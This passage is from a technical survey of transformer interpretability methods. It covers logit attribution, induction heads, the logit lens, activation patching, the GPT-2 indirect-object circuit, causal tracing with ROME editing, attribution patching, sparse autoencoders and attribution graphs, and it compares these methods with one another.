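and each component's contribution is its own dot product with u_Mary − u_John. The contributions add up to the score, as completeness requires. Taking the difference between two logits also removes anything that raises both equally, such as the function that Lerma and Lucas added to the logits to mislead Grad-CAM.

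The formula leaves out layer normalization, which rescales the vector before the multiplication. It subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies learned weights and constants. Elhage and colleagues point out that every step except the division is a fixed linear operation plus a constant, so researchers can merge those steps into the neighbouring weights. The division uses a single number s, which is the same for all the components at that position.

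Suppose that before the division the embedding contributes 1, head A 8, head B −3 and the MLPs 1. The total is 7, and dividing by s = 2 gives a score of 3.5, to which head A contributes 4. Without head A the total would be −1, but s would also change, because it is computed from the changed vector. If s fell to 1.6, the score would be about −0.6 instead of −0.5. The split is therefore exact for the original run, but only approximately predicts the effect of removing a head. Wang and his co-authors left the scaling out of one such calculation because the approximations were complicated and gave similar results.

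This kind of contribution also includes only a component's direct effect on the output. A head can strongly affect the output by changing what later heads copy, even if it contributes nothing directly.

### Reading rules from the weights

The output of one attention head at position i is

hᵢ = Σⱼ AᵢⱼWxⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the proportion of attention that position i gives to position j, and W is a fixed table of weights. The proportions determine where the head copies from, and W determines what it copies and how that affects the output. Elhage and his co-authors used this separation to study very small transformers that had attention layers but no MLPs.

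A model with no layers can only learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". One attention layer adds rules about three tokens, which Elhage and his co-authors could read directly from the weights. For example, one head can raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The head stores the link from "in" and "at" back to "keep" separately from the link between "keep" and the next word, so if it raises both correct phrases, it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They found many errors of this type in the weights. A saliency map of one output could not have predicted these errors, because it doesn't show what the model would do with other sentences.

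In a model with two layers, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and later another "D". A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the vector at "urs" records that "D" came before it. At the new "D", a head in the second layer uses this information to attend to "urs" and raise the probability that "urs" comes next. Elhage and his co-authors call the second head an induction head. They tested their account on random sequences of tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of language could not help, and the heads still attended to the right positions.

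Induction heads also show how attribution can go wrong for text. If the head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, small changes to the vector at "urs" barely affect that attention, which is another case of the saturation problem. Elhage and his co-authors suggest that a gradient method would therefore give little credit to the earlier "D", although that token determined where the head attended.

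These results come from toy models. MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, and their nonlinear functions prevent the same kind of expansion. Elhage and his co-authors called the lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness of their work.

### Reading a vector through the vocabulary

A transformer multiplies its final vector with the token vectors u to make a prediction, and researchers can try the same multiplication halfway through the network. The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced this method as the logit lens and applied it to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the leading prediction in the middle layers was "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor", and later layers changed this to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", an early prediction was "million", the final prediction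 was a comma, and the actual text continued with "billion".

The lens also shows at which layer a model reaches its answer. In a text that repeated the words "when people say plasma", the model predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but only in its last layers. A heat map over the prompt might mark the first "plasma" but would not show at which layer the prediction appeared.

The method works only if the layers share a way of representing words, and the transformer's design doesn't guarantee that they do. *interpreting GPT* describes a hypothetical model in which each layer rotates the vector before using it. This model could perform the same computation as GPT-2, but its intermediate vectors would be unreadable. The post suggests two reasons why this doesn't happen in GPT-2: each layer adds a change to the existing vector instead of replacing it, and training favours small weights, which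 spreads the computation over many small changes.

Other transformers fit the pattern less well. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens is unreliable and failed to produce plausible predictions for the language models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. On one prompt, the lens showed nothing interpretable before layer 21 of a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters. The paper attributes this to representations drifting from layer to layer, and its tuned lens learns a correction for each layer. Even a good lens shows only the part of a vector that resembles a prediction of the next word. The rest may hold information that other positions use later.

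### Activation patching

The methods so far describe what a vector contains or contributes, while activation patching tests whether the model uses it. The procedure below uses the two prompts about Mary and John, and its score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, in which John gives the drink, and save all the vectors. Suppose the score is +3.
2. Run it on the altered prompt, in which Mary gives the drink. Suppose the score is −3.
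3. Run the altered prompt again, but at one layer and one position replace the vector with the saved one. Let the model compute everything after that as usual.
4. Record the new score. Suppose it is +1.5.

The share of the gap that the patch restored is

(patched − altered) / (clean − altered) = (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75

or 75 percent. Repeating this for every layer and position gives a map of the model's interior, laid out as a grid with layers on one side and tokens on the other.

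The correct values at the edges of this grid are known in advance, unlike those in a saliency map. Replacing the vector at the tenth position before the first layer restores 100 percent, because it makes the two inputs identical. Replacing the vector at the fourteenth position after the last layer also restores 100 percent, because the model predicts the next token from that vector. The cells in between show where the information travels. If the tenth position stops mattering at about the layer where the fourteenth starts to matter, attention heads around that layer probably moved the information.

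The same information passes through many layers, and a vector from any one of them may close the whole gap, so the percentages can add up to far more than 100. A figure of 75 percent therefore doesn't mean that the vector accounts for three quarters of the answer.

The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Suppose that either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary". Copying one clean head into the altered run restores the answer, but copying one altered head into the clean run changes nothing. Occlusion has the same problem when either of two wheels is enough to identify a car, because covering one wheel changes nothing. If the answer requires both heads, copying in one clean head restores little, while copying in one altered head does great damage.

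The altered prompt serves as the baseline. Swapping the second name reveals the components that distinguish the repeated name from the other one, but not those that make the model predict a name at all, because they behave the same way in both runs. Researchers need a different comparison to study those components.

Each cell of the grid takes one forward pass, so a model with 100 layers and a prompt of 1,000 tokens could need 100,000 passes. For this reason, researchers also use gradients to estimate the results.

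### How GPT-2 finds the indirect object

Wang and co-authors applied a version of patching to the whole task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3 percent of the time. The correct name's logit was 3.56 higher on average.

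They patched in the opposite direction, inserting vectors from an altered prompt into the clean run. The altered prompts kept the template but used three unrelated names, so the grammar stayed the same and no name was repeated. They also restricted each patch to particular routes, such as the direct route from a head to the logits. This method, which they called path patching, separates a head's own effect from the effects it has through other heads. They started with the heads that affect the logits directly, then worked backwards to the heads that influence those.

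The researchers identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and sorted them into seven classes. The table describes the heads' roles when the correct answer is "Mary".

| Heads | Role |
|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Previous Token and Induction (two classes) | Provide the same signal by another route, through the token after the first "John" |
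| S-Inhibition | At the last position, pick up this signal and steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | At the last position, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | Attend to the same name and lower its logit |
| Backup Name Mover | Take over if the Name Movers are removed |

Wang and his co-authors also had evidence for these roles beyond patching. The three Name Movers' attention to "Mary" averaged 0.59. High attention alone would show only which positions the heads read from, which is the central problem in the dispute over attention weights, so the researchers also tested what the heads copy. They applied a head's weights to the vector of a name and checked which tokens the result favoured. For each Name Mover, the name itself was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

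If the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, as this account implies, then repeating both names should confuse it. The researchers tested this by adding a sentence that repeats "Mary", such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent without the added sentence. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4 percent, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

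### How complete the account is

When Wang and his co-authors replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the circuit achieved 87 percent of the full model's score. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads fell short of the full score by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit. A close match in performance therefore doesn't show that a circuit includes every head the model uses.

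Removing all the Name Mover heads lowered the score by only 5 percent, because eight backup heads took over their function. A researcher who judged importance by removal alone would have concluded that the Name Movers hardly mattered.

Wang and his co-authors therefore tested whether the circuit and the full model still behaved alike after the same heads were removed from both. The two behaved alike when the researchers removed heads at random or one class at a time. But a search for the most damaging combinations found sets of heads whose removal made the two scores differ by up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original score. The circuit must be missing something that the full model can use when those heads are gone.

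The study also explains how heads move names but explains little about what the MLPs contribute. The model still did well when the researchers removed any single MLP except the first, but it failed when they removed all the later ones together. A preliminary analysis of the next larger GPT-2 again found a small set of heads with direct effects on the output, but not all of them attended to the names.

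The task is still used as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it because success is easy to score and results can be compared with earlier work. It reports 79.7 percent accuracy for GPT-2 small. This may not be comparable with the 99.3 percent that Wang and his co-authors reported, because they checked only which of the two names had the higher logit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 lists the circuit's main types of attention head and attributes the discovery to Anthropic, although Wang and his co-authors worked at Redwood Research and Berkeley. Because a language model can recite this circuit from memory, finding it is no longer a good test of whether an automated system can discover circuits.

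### Causal tracing and the editing of facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues used patching to find where a model retrieves a fact in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Their method, causal tracing, also uses three runs. In the clean run, the model receives the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the corrupted run, it receives the same prompt with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The third run repeats the corrupted one but restores a single vector from the clean run.

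The researchers ran this test on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, or 47 percent of the loss. At the same token, restoring only MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. The researchers proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject once the model has read its full name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They reported that tracing was more informative than Integrated Gradients.

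Causal tracing gives up one of the advantages of text because its noisy embeddings correspond to no real words. The corrupted run may partly show how the model reacts to a kind of input it has never seen, as can happen when part of a photograph is blanked out. Meng and his co-authors found similar results with different kinds of noise, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

Meng and his co-authors then tested their proposal by changing weights with a method called ROME. It treats one weight table W in an MLP as a lookup table, in which a vector k for the subject retrieves a vector v for what the model associates with it. ROME changes W so that Wk equals a new v, for instance one that makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris, while disturbing other entries as little as possible. On one benchmark, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time. Ordinary further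 training of a single layer reached 99.6 percent, so ROME's score alone is weak support for the idea that tracing had found the right place. They relied more on a harder test, in which they report that ROME's edits carried over to rephrased prompts and left other subjects unaffected, while rival methods achieved only one of the two.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing results predict how well edits to individual facts work. It used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For each fact and layer, it measured the share of the lost probability that tracing restored, calculated as in the Mary and John example, and how well a ROME edit at that layer worked. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained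 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

The correlation may have been weak partly because the success of the edits varied little. Edits achieved 99 percent of the possible gain in probability at layer 6, and over 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with other measures of success, including how well an edit carried over to rephrased prompts. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where knowing a fact's location should have helped more. Tracing helped most when they trained the model to give the right answer despite the kind of noise that tracing adds to the prompt, but it still explained only about 3 percent more of the variation in success.

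Hase and his co-authors suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers have added to the residual stream. Meng and his co-authors had made a related conjecture that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. The additive structure that makes it easy to copy a vector into a run would then also make the location of an edit less important. Tracing shows where a representation carries the fact during a run, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. A successful edit therefore doesn't confirm that the fact was stored in that layer, and tracing results can be correct even if they fail to predict which edits work. Hase and his co-authors tested only two models and short English statements of fact, so the relation between tracing and editing may differ for other kinds of knowledge.

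### Where the tidy picture breaks down

The vector at a token's position soon stops describing just that token. *interpreting GPT* found that after one layer of GPT-2, the vectors already looked more like the final prediction than like the input. In an example from Hase and his co-authors, the model splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le". "le" means nothing alone, but according to Meng and his co-authors, the model recalls facts about the whole subject in the vector at such a last token. For this to work, attention must first have brought information from the rest of the name to that position.

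Because information mixes between positions, a vector cannot be assumed to represent only the word at its position. This is less of a problem for patching with prompts that differ in one word, because any difference between the two runs, at any position, must come from that word.

Each vector also holds many features. Elhage and his co-authors calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the number of MLP neurons that have written to the residual stream is about 100 times the number of dimensions in the stream. They suspect that models represent more features than there are dimensions, which they call superposition. Replacing a vector replaces all of its features, so a successful patch shows where the relevant information is but not which part of the vector holds it. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate the features.

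Redundancy is harder to account for when designing a test. Wang and his co-authors guessed that GPT-2 has backup heads because it was trained with dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. In a later discussion, researchers mentioned backup heads in GPT-Neo too, which was trained without dropout, so the cause may be more general.

Olah and colleagues described circuits in InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier, in 2020, before researchers did so in transformers. Elhage and his co-authors write that the regular structure of convolutions helped greatly, because researchers can lay out the weights between two units as a small picture. For two units that detect curves, the picture shows that one excites the other along the line of the curve, which would be hard to see in 25 separate weights. Individual neurons were also easier to interpret in the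 older image networks than in language models, where Elhage and his co-authors found this much harder than they had hoped.

### What depends on tokens

The table separates the properties behind each step.

| What researchers do | What makes it possible |
|---|---|
| Change one meaningful unit and keep the input normal | Text made of words that people can replace |
| Compare and exchange vectors position by position | Token positions that line up between two prompts |
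| Trace all movement of information between positions | Attention as the only route between them |
| Split a logit into contributions | Layers that add their outputs, and a linear last step |
| Read an intermediate vector as a list of words | Layers with a shared representation, and a vocabulary people can read |

Only one of these steps requires token positions, but patching a single position relies on that step. A convolutional network also has positions, since each layer keeps a vector of channel values for every image location. But at every layer, its filters move information between neighbouring locations and process it in the same operation. In a transformer, only the attention heads move information between positions, so a researcher can find all such movement by looking at them.

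Additive layers are not specific to text models. ResNets, which are image classifiers with skip connections, also add each layer's output to a running total, though Elhage and his co-authors note that ResNets apply nonlinear functions to the total itself and transformers do not. A text model without these sums would still have tokens, but researchers could not split its logits as simply.

Other models help to separate these influences. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) looked for the states that matter for recalling facts in Mamba, a language model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention, and applied ROME to several of its weight tables. Researchers could therefore try both methods on a model that processes text as tokens but isn't a transformer. Earlier work on a convolutional network had also treated a layer as a lookup table.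 Meng and his co-authors took the idea of inserting a new entry from that work, where the calculation was more laborious.

Vision transformers cut a photograph into patches and treat each patch as a token, so they have separate streams, attention and additive layers, but no words. Yet some researchers report that they are harder to interpret than convolutional networks. The patch positions help somewhat. In the study of breast scans, Poolpol and colleagues could stop a transformer from using a patch without painting over it, which avoided the damage that black squares did. But a patch may contain half a wheel and some road, and it is harder to swap for another patch than "John" is for "Mary". If vision transformers are indeed harder to interpret, the ease of studying language models probably comes more from readable, replaceable words than from tokens themselves.

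## Attribution and randomization tests applied inside transformers

Activation patching takes one forward pass for each component it tests. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, for one prompt of 1,024 tokens, so patching each of them would take 2.7 billion forward passes. To avoid this, researchers applied the gradient methods they had developed for pixels to internal components, where the methods showed the same weaknesses.

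### Attribution patching

Let a be a component's activation on the original prompt, a′ its activation on the altered prompt, and L the output score, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Patching measures L(a′) − L(a). Over a short distance L is nearly a straight line, so its change is about the distance times the slope:

estimate = (a′ − a) × ∂L/∂a

Neel Nanda proposed this method, attribution patching, in a blog post. If the activation a is a vector, one multiplies the matching entries and adds the products. The formula has the same form as gradient times (input minus baseline), (x − x′) × ∂f/∂x, with a component in place of the pixel and the altered prompt in place of the black image. The only difference in form is the sign, because patching moves the model towards the baseline.

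One forward pass on each prompt gives a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient. In the Chinchilla example, three passes therefore replace 2.7 billion. Researchers can then run the actual patch on the few components with the largest estimates, which Kramár and his co-authors call verification. This reveals components whose effects were overestimated, but it doesn't find important components with estimates near zero, because researchers don't patch those.

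Saturation can hide a component in this way. Suppose L = min(1, a), and a patch replaces a = 2 with a′ = 0. The score falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimate is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0. If the patch instead replaces 0 with 2, the gradient at 0 is 1 and the estimate is 2, twice the true change.

Attention saturates too. A head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it could attend to, and turns the resulting scores into proportions. If there are only two positions and one scores 6 higher, the higher-scoring position gets 99.75 percent of the attention. Patching the query so that the two scores are equal lowers that share to 50 percent, a drop of 49.75 percentage points. Attribution patching multiplies the slope at the starting point, about 0.0025, by the change of 6 in the score difference, which gives an estimated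 drop of only about 1.5 points.

### Correcting the estimates

Kramár and his co-authors correct this by calculating the new attention proportions exactly and using the gradient only for the steps that follow. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

They also found an error unrelated to saturation. A component can raise the score directly and lower it through later layers. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. An estimate that overstates the indirect effect by 10% gives 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, only a tenth of the true total. Their remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient at one layer at a time, recalculates the estimate each time and averages the absolute values. When it blocks the layer that carries the −9.9, the estimate becomes 10, so the component no longer looks negligible.

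Attribution patching with both corrections is called AtP*. Tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters measured how many forward passes each method needed to find and verify the components with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching outperformed every alternative tested, including patching random groups of components, and the corrections improved it further. GradDrop adds one backward pass per layer, and it helped less when results were averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. Patching random subsets of the low-ranked components gives an upper limit on the effects that the method may have missed.

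Integrated Gradients also avoids the saturation problem, and for min(1, a) it gives the correct change of −1. For a single component, the exact integral equals the patching effect because of completeness. But following each component along its own path with ten gradient steps takes more computation than patching it once. The method saves computation only if all components move along the path together, and completeness then applies only to the sum of their attributions.

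Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a term for curvature:

estimate = (a′ − a) × ∂L/∂a + ½ × (a′ − a)² × ∂²L/∂a²

They also split the patch into several short steps and apply this formula at each step. The table shows the error for the five components (attention heads or others) with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Names" is the task with Mary and John.

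| Model and task | Attribution patching | With curvature, one step | With curvature, five steps | Integrated Gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |

The correction works very well on GPT-2 and Llama. On Pythia-410M, a single step overshoots and doubles the error. The errors that remain on Pythia-410M and Gemma are puzzling, because more steps should bring Integrated Gradients closer to the exact effect. With 35 steps, the error on Pythia-410M was about 18.5 percent, slightly higher than with ten. This suggests that the estimates and the exact measurements were not of quite the same quantity, so the errors in the table may not come from the gradient alone.

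The extra compute is also hard to justify for one component at a time. The curvature correction takes one forward and two backward passes per component, whereas exact patching takes one forward pass. Zhang and Wang's more lasting contribution may be their finding that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component alone, and almost uncorrelated with it. A correction based only on the component's own nonlinear function therefore misses most of the error.

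*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) also brought back layer-wise relevance propagation. It multiplies the change in activation by a relevance coefficient instead of a gradient. Its rules treat the attention proportions and the divisor in layer normalization as constants. At the activation functions, they replace the slope with the ratio of output to input, the same substitution that had given poor results in sigmoid networks. Many transformers use GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, for which this ratio always lies between 0 and 1, so it can't grow without bound as the input approaches zero, as the sigmoid's does.

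They compared both methods with exact patching across 100 pairs of prompts for the names task. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for their method. The gains were smaller for attention outputs, which is understandable because a rule that fixes the attention proportions can't capture a change in where a head attends. Correlation doesn't measure scale, so it would stay the same if every estimate were half the correct size.

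The newest approach measures some neurons exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to correct the others. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measured 256 neurons per layer. Some were a representative sample, and the rest were those with the largest estimates. They then added the sample's median error to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. For example, if five sampled neurons have errors of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50, the correction is 0.03, and the extreme value doesn't affect it.

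On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with spending the same time measuring the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When they based the correction on the neurons with the largest estimates, the error rose in eight of nine settings. Learning each attention head's typical error from earlier prompts reduced the error of average effects by 75 to 79 percent on factual questions, but increased it by 52 percent on the names task with Qwen2.5-7B, probably because they had chosen heads with large estimates for calibration.

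### Features in place of neurons

Even an exact effect may be hard to interpret, because a neuron or a residual-stream vector can hold several features at once. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network trained to rewrite a vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_nd_n

The directions dᵢ are the same for every text, but the activations fᵢ vary, and training keeps nearly all of the activations at zero for any given token. For GPT-2 small, a vector of 768 numbers may be represented using 32,768 possible features. Researchers name a feature from the texts that activate it most strongly, or have a language model do so.

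Attribution methods can now score features learned by autoencoders instead of pixels. Multiplying a feature's activation by the gradient along its direction estimates the effect of setting the feature to zero. Rezaei Jafari and her co-authors used such scores to find which features Pythia-70M needs to make a verb agree with its subject. About 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Their relevance method found sets of features about as good as those from Integrated Gradients with ten steps, using less computation. But removing the part of the residual stream that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct severely damaged performance, so the features left out something the model needs.

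### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues extended this approach from single features to the connections between them in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They replaced the model's MLPs with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but are trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. The resulting replacement model computes with sparse features.

An attribution graph describes how the replacement model handles one prompt. Its nodes are the features active at each token position, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the likely next tokens, and "error nodes" for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. An edge is the direct contribution of one node to another:

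edge = activation of the source × weight from source to target

Like Rezaei Jafari and her co-authors, the researchers hold the attention proportions and normalization divisors at their values from the original run, so that each pair of features has a fixed weight. Everything between two features is then linear, and the edges into a feature add up to its input, apart from constants. If one source has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1. If another contributes 0.6 and an error node contributes −0.2, the target receives 1.4. This is gradient times input with a baseline of zero, and it is exact because the attention proportions and divisors are frozen.

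The graph can't explain the frozen parts. For the sentence about Mary and John, a graph could show that information about "Mary" reached the last position, but not how the S-Inhibition heads steered attention away from "John", which is the central step in the circuit that Wang and his co-authors found. Error nodes leave another gap, since a strong edge from one shows only that something unidentified mattered. A transcoder might also produce an MLP's output by different steps from the MLP itself, in which case the graph would misdescribe the original model even if it described the replacement correctly.

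For this reason, the researchers test their graphs on the original model by suppressing or amplifying a feature and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. If a graph has a strong positive edge from a feature for Texas to the output "Austin", suppressing that feature should lower the logit of "Austin". A failed prediction is evidence against the graph, while a successful one confirms that the feature has an effect, though the effect may also have travelled by routes that the graph doesn't show.

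### Comparing the methods by intervention

Researchers used to test each new method in their own way, which made results hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a common benchmark with four tasks: the names task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. One part tests how well a method finds a circuit. The researchers keep the circuit's activations and patch everything outside it with values from an altered prompt. Faithfulness is then

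(score of the circuit − score with everything patched) / (score of the full model − score with everything patched)

If the three scores are 3 for the circuit, 0 with everything patched and 4 for the full model, faithfulness is 0.75. A circuit that leaves out components working against the correct answer, such as the Negative Name Movers, might score 5, which gives a faithfulness of 1.25. That is a good result if the aim is to find components that help produce the correct answer, but if the aim is to reproduce the model's behaviour, the extra 0.25 should count as an error. The benchmark reports a separate measure for each aim and combines results from circuits of many sizes.

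Attribution methods and methods that learn directly which components to keep did best at finding circuits. Attribution patching and related methods are therefore useful despite their errors. This test is harder than estimating the effect of one patch at a time because it changes many components at once. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later contest on the same benchmark, reports good results from combining several methods and from discarding components whose effects were unstable.

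Sparse autoencoders did worse in another part of the benchmark, which tests how well methods locate where a model stores a particular variable, such as which answer position is correct. The test is whether changing the variable there changes the output as expected. The best results came from a supervised method, which learns the relevant directions using known values of the variable. Autoencoder features were no better than the ordinary entries of the model's vectors. This second comparison is stronger evidence against autoencoders, because the ordinary entries, unlike the supervised method, had no extra information.

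The pixel methods have also been tested on autoencoder features. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained small classifiers to judge film-review sentences from the features in one layer of GPT-2 small. They scored 116 features with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. They then changed each feature inside GPT-2 and measured the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

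For the nonlinear classifier, the rankings from the three methods correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80. But SHAP and Integrated Gradients each correlated at only about 0.28 with the size of the measured effects, and none of the three methods reliably predicted their direction. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

The SHAP scores explained the classifier, while the interventions measured the language model. A feature can matter to one and not the other, so the low correlations don't show that SHAP misdescribed anything. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design to test whether a feature matters to the language model itself and not just to the classifier. Their result is mainly a reason not to use scores for such a classifier to explain the language model.

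They also edited sentences so they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause, a feature that had changed outranked an unchanged one 79 percent of the time. When they deleted a sentiment word, this happened 52 percent of the time, which is close to chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The position of the edit may also have contributed to the difference, because they added clauses at the end of a sentence and read the features only at its last token, whereas a deleted word could be anywhere.

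### Autoencoders on random transformers

The sanity check that Adebayo and his co-authors applied to saliency maps can be applied directly to sparse autoencoders, by testing whether their features look different when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained token embeddings, and others had random ones. As a control, they took the trained models and gave each occurrence of a token a new random embedding.

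They judged the features with a common automatic test. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes an explanation of what the feature responds to. It then sees passages with some tokens marked and has to decide from the explanation alone whether those tokens activate the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while those for the control were near chance. In the smallest models, random weights scored lower than trained ones. Standard measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructs its input were often similar for trained and random weights.

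Features learned from a random transformer can have clear explanations because the transformer still represents different words differently. Every occurrence of "dog" starts with the same embedding, and the vectors remain similar after passing through the random layers. An autoencoder can then learn a feature for "dog", and the explanation "responds to the word dog" will be correct. In the control, nothing marks two occurrences of "dog" as the same word, so the autoencoder cannot learn this feature.

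Heap and his co-authors did find a difference between trained and random models when they calculated the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens. This entropy is 0 bits if the feature responds to one token and 2 bits if it responds equally to four. In trained models, it rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In models with random weights, it tended to stay low. Entropy doesn't measure abstraction directly, since a feature that responds equally to four unrelated words also gets 2 bits, but the difference shows that the autoencoders had found different kinds of features in the two kinds of model.

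Yona and Greenfeld had argued that a random network's map of an image with a single object may be correct. Heap and his co-authors also allow that an autoencoder may faithfully describe the simple computation of a random transformer. If so, the problem is the scores that researchers use to claim they have found learned concepts. The change in their paper's title fits this interpretation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares autoencoders with random baselines, cites the paper by its earlier title, "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers".

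Other comparisons have found differences between trained and random models. Heap and his co-authors cite work by Bricken and colleagues, in which automatic scores clearly distinguished trained from random single-layer transformers. They also cite a study of chess and other board games, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models. They reply that games are unlike language. A rare word is already sparse and meaningful before any model processes it, whereas a knight fork is a relation between pieces that a model has to work out. If that is right, the random baseline matters most for language, where researchers use autoencoders most.

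### Do mechanistic methods repeat the faults of saliency maps?

The critics' best argument is about how researchers name features. Someone who reads twenty passages that activate a feature will usually think of a plausible description, much as someone who sees a bright patch on a rooster's comb will think of a reason for the label. Xie and Al-Moubayed point out that this procedure shows when a feature is active but not what it causes. Such descriptions can score well even in the random transformers, which have no learned computation to describe. Critics can add that much of the evidence comes from tasks with a one-word answer and a carefully matched altered prompt. Rezaei Jafari and her co-authors list free-form text and cases without a known altered prompt as future work.

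Defenders can answer that they can measure a component's effect. Image researchers could also delete pixels, but the holes themselves disrupted the network. Patching from a second ordinary prompt gives each component a value it takes in normal use, which Mueller and his co-authors cite as an advantage. Several attribution methods have now gone through the same tests, and some did clearly better than others. The benchmark's developers take this as evidence of real progress. The retraining and deletion tests for images achieved less, since the ranking of methods often depended on how researchers filled the holes.

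The measured effect still depends on choices like those behind a saliency map. Mueller and his co-authors acknowledge that the altered prompt largely defines the task. If it replaces a name with a random one, the test measures whether the model scores the correct name above a random name, and different components may matter. Saliency maps have the same problem with the choice of baseline, although an altered sentence is easier to interpret than a black image because people can read what changed. Patching many components at once can also create combinations of values that never occur in normal use, even if each value is ordinary on its own.

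The defenders have the better case on which components matter, because anyone who doubts an estimate can check it by patching the component, but the critics have the better case on what the components mean. Researchers could test a description of a feature in a similar way. They would use the description to predict how amplifying the feature will change the output, then amplify it and compare their success with that of predictions for random directions of the same size.
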